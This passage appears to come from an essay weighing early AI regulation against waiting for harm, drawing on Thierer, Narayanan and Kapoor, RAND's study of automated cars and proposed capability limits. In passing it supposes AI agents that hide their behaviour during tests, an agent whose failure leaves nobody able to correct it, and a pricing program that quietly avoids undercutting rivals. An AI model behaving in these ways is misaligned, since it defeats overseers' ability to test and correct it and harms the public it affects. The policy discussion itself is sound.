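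PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The companies therefore share an aim but have not yet agreed on a measure. Even if they agreed on one, a voluntary limit would bind only those who accepted it, and outsiders would need a way to check scores that each company calculates on private data.

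### The case for waiting

By contrast, Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. His main concern is that rules based on the worst imaginable outcomes also prevent the best ones, and that nobody notices the lost benefits. He argues that courts, recalls and consumer protection law can deal with most problems as they appear, when everyone has better information.

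The record of robotaxis partly supports waiting. California let Waymo operate and responded to each specific failure it saw. A regulator in 2015 would probably not have thought to write a rule about cars that pass a school bus because their software classifies them as blocking it.

Waiting for harm before acting works only if someone notices the harm and connects it to its cause. A television station filmed a Waymo car passing a school bus, but customers who pay slightly too much have no reason to suspect that a pricing program has learned not to undercut its rival. Courts also could not compensate anyone after a disaster that killed everyone.

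Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The slow pace would give governments time to respond. They warn that drastic controls on who may build AI could concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile. They prefer *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, whatever causes them.

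Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for robots and vehicles than for software agents. A robotaxi company has to buy cars and win permission city by city, while a software company can release a new agent to millions of users in a day. The rapid mathematical results of 2026 show that abilities can arrive suddenly, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an ability is not the same as widespread use. They are less opposed to early action than they sound, because they support transparency and incident reporting now.

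### What does it cost to wait for safer cars?

Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND Corporation's *The Enemy of Good*, estimated how road deaths in the United States would differ if automated cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than 75% or 90% safer. They tested hundreds of sets of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and the difference over several decades was often more than half a million lives.

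A smaller example with invented numbers shows why, and which assumptions matter. Suppose automated cars could take over driving that now kills 4,000 people a year. They start out 10% safer than people and improve by 10 percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. Over 12 years:

| Policy | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Release the cars now | 28,800 |
| Wait until they are 90% safer, in year 9 | 14,400 |
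| Release now, but a crash leads to a ban from year 3 | 1,200 |

The second row assumes that the cars improve just as fast without driving in public. If they improved at half the speed, they would not be ready within the 12 years, and waiting would save nobody. The case for early release is therefore stronger if companies are right that experience on the road is irreplaceable.

The third row shows the main risk of early release. If an early disaster makes the public lose trust and leads to a ban, the cars may save fewer lives than under a cautious policy. With these numbers, early release is better on average unless the chance of such a ban is above about 52%. A real ban would probably be shorter than the one assumed here or cover fewer roads, like California's bar on motorways, which would make early release look better still.

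RAND's result strongly supports allowing cars that are somewhat safer than human drivers, but not cars whose safety is unknown. It also depends on regulators being able to detect when a car has become more dangerous and withdraw it.

### Where the sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether people can undo the harm. A government that waits for harm learns by trial and error, which is safe only if it can survive its mistakes. If a cooling policy fails, operators can return to the old rules the same afternoon. Nobody can undo a death caused by a robotaxi, but a regulator can take the fleet off the road before the error is repeated many times. Cohen's agent is the extreme case, because one failure might leave nobody able to correct it. People who think such an agent is impossible or distant will see less need for early rules.

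The sides also disagree about whether there will be warning signs. Thierer's approach works well for robotaxis, because their failures happen in public, but badly for a recommender that slowly changes its users' tastes. Reward Reports would help most with systems like the recommender, where the design is easier to inspect than the damage, and less with an agent that hides its behaviour during tests.

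Delay also does more harm in some cases than in others. Holding back a car that is safer than human drivers leads to avoidable deaths every year. Requiring a video service to justify a longer horizon before using it would do very little harm. For the most capable agents, the harm from delay is uncertain and could be very large, because the abilities that worry Pachocki might also speed up medical research.

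Some measures make sense whichever side is right. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that early policies on the automation of AI research should focus on serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if the feared risks prove unlikely. It adds that they should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulatory apparatus prone to misuse. Reward Reports and incident reporting meet these standards fairly well. A ban on long-term planning agents would focus on serious and irreversible harm, but it would bring few benefits if the danger proved unlikely, and the agency enforcing it would have a great deal of power.

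If a government restricts such agents, it could put an expiry date in the law. Legislators would then have to re-examine the evidence after a few years, and the decision would be easier to correct, as Collingridge recommended. The date would have to account for how fast the field moves, since Pachocki forecasts that the next surge of progress could begin within months.
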